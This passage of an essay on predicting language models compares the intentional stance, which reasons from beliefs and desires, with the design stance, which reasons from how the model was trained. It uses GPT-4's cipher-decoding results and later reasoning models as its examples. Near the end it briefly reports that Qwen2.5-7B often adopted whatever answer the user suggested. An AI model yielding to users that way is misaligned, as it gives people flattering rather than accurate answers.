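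Anyone who has a language model's weights can predict its replies without reasoning about beliefs and desires, by running a copy on the same context and seeing how likely each reply is. This is more accurate than reasoning from beliefs, but it requires the exact text and a new run for every context. A programmer deciding whether to trust an agent with next month's work doesn't yet know what files or error messages the agent will encounter, but she can still reason from what it will probably believe and want.

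The design stance is most useful when it predicts the failure itself, as McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) showed in *Embers of Autoregression*. They reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even in a task where likelihood ought not to matter. One such task was decoding a simple cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet. The rule works equally well for a sensible sentence and an odd string of words.

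GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. Belief-desire prediction does badly here, because GPT-4 should have done about as well on both kinds of message if it knew the rule and wanted to apply it, and failed on both if it didn't know the rule. Someone who knew about GPT-4's training could have predicted that it would do worse when the answer was unlikely.

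Reasoning has made failures of this kind much less common since GPT-4. When McCoy and colleagues repeated their tests in 2024 on o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, it did far better than earlier models, but likely answers were still easier for it. The 2026 results on GPT-5's recall of Wikipedia facts follow the same pattern. GPT-5 did worse on reverse questions, as we would expect from next-word training, but reasoning first nearly closed the gap. The design stance still predicted the direction of the error, but ignoring it would have made predictions about the reasoning version only slightly less accurate.

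The two stances can contribute to one forecast. In the cipher task, we can use the intentional stance to predict that GPT-4 will try to decode the message, and therefore what a successful reply would contain. We can then use what we know about how developers trained the model to estimate how likely it is to succeed, but neither stance lets us predict which word it will get wrong.

The main objection to changing stance is the same as the objection to adding believers. Someone who turns to the design stance after every failed prediction never has to admit that an attribution was wrong. As with adding believers, the predictor can answer this objection by saying in advance when to change. For example, we might predict from beliefs unless a question reverses the order of the training text and the model has to answer without reasoning. For a small model, we might add another exception for messages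 in which the user suggests an answer.

Each exception we add makes our predictions depend less on the model's apparent beliefs. A capable coding agent may need only a few exceptions, and we will still base most of our predictions on its apparent beliefs about the code. With a small model such as Qwen2.5-7B, which often adopted whatever answer the user named, apparent beliefs may help us predict very little. The intentional stance can therefore work well for some models and poorly for others, and its accuracy can also vary within one model, for example by predicting its coding well but not its answers under pushback.
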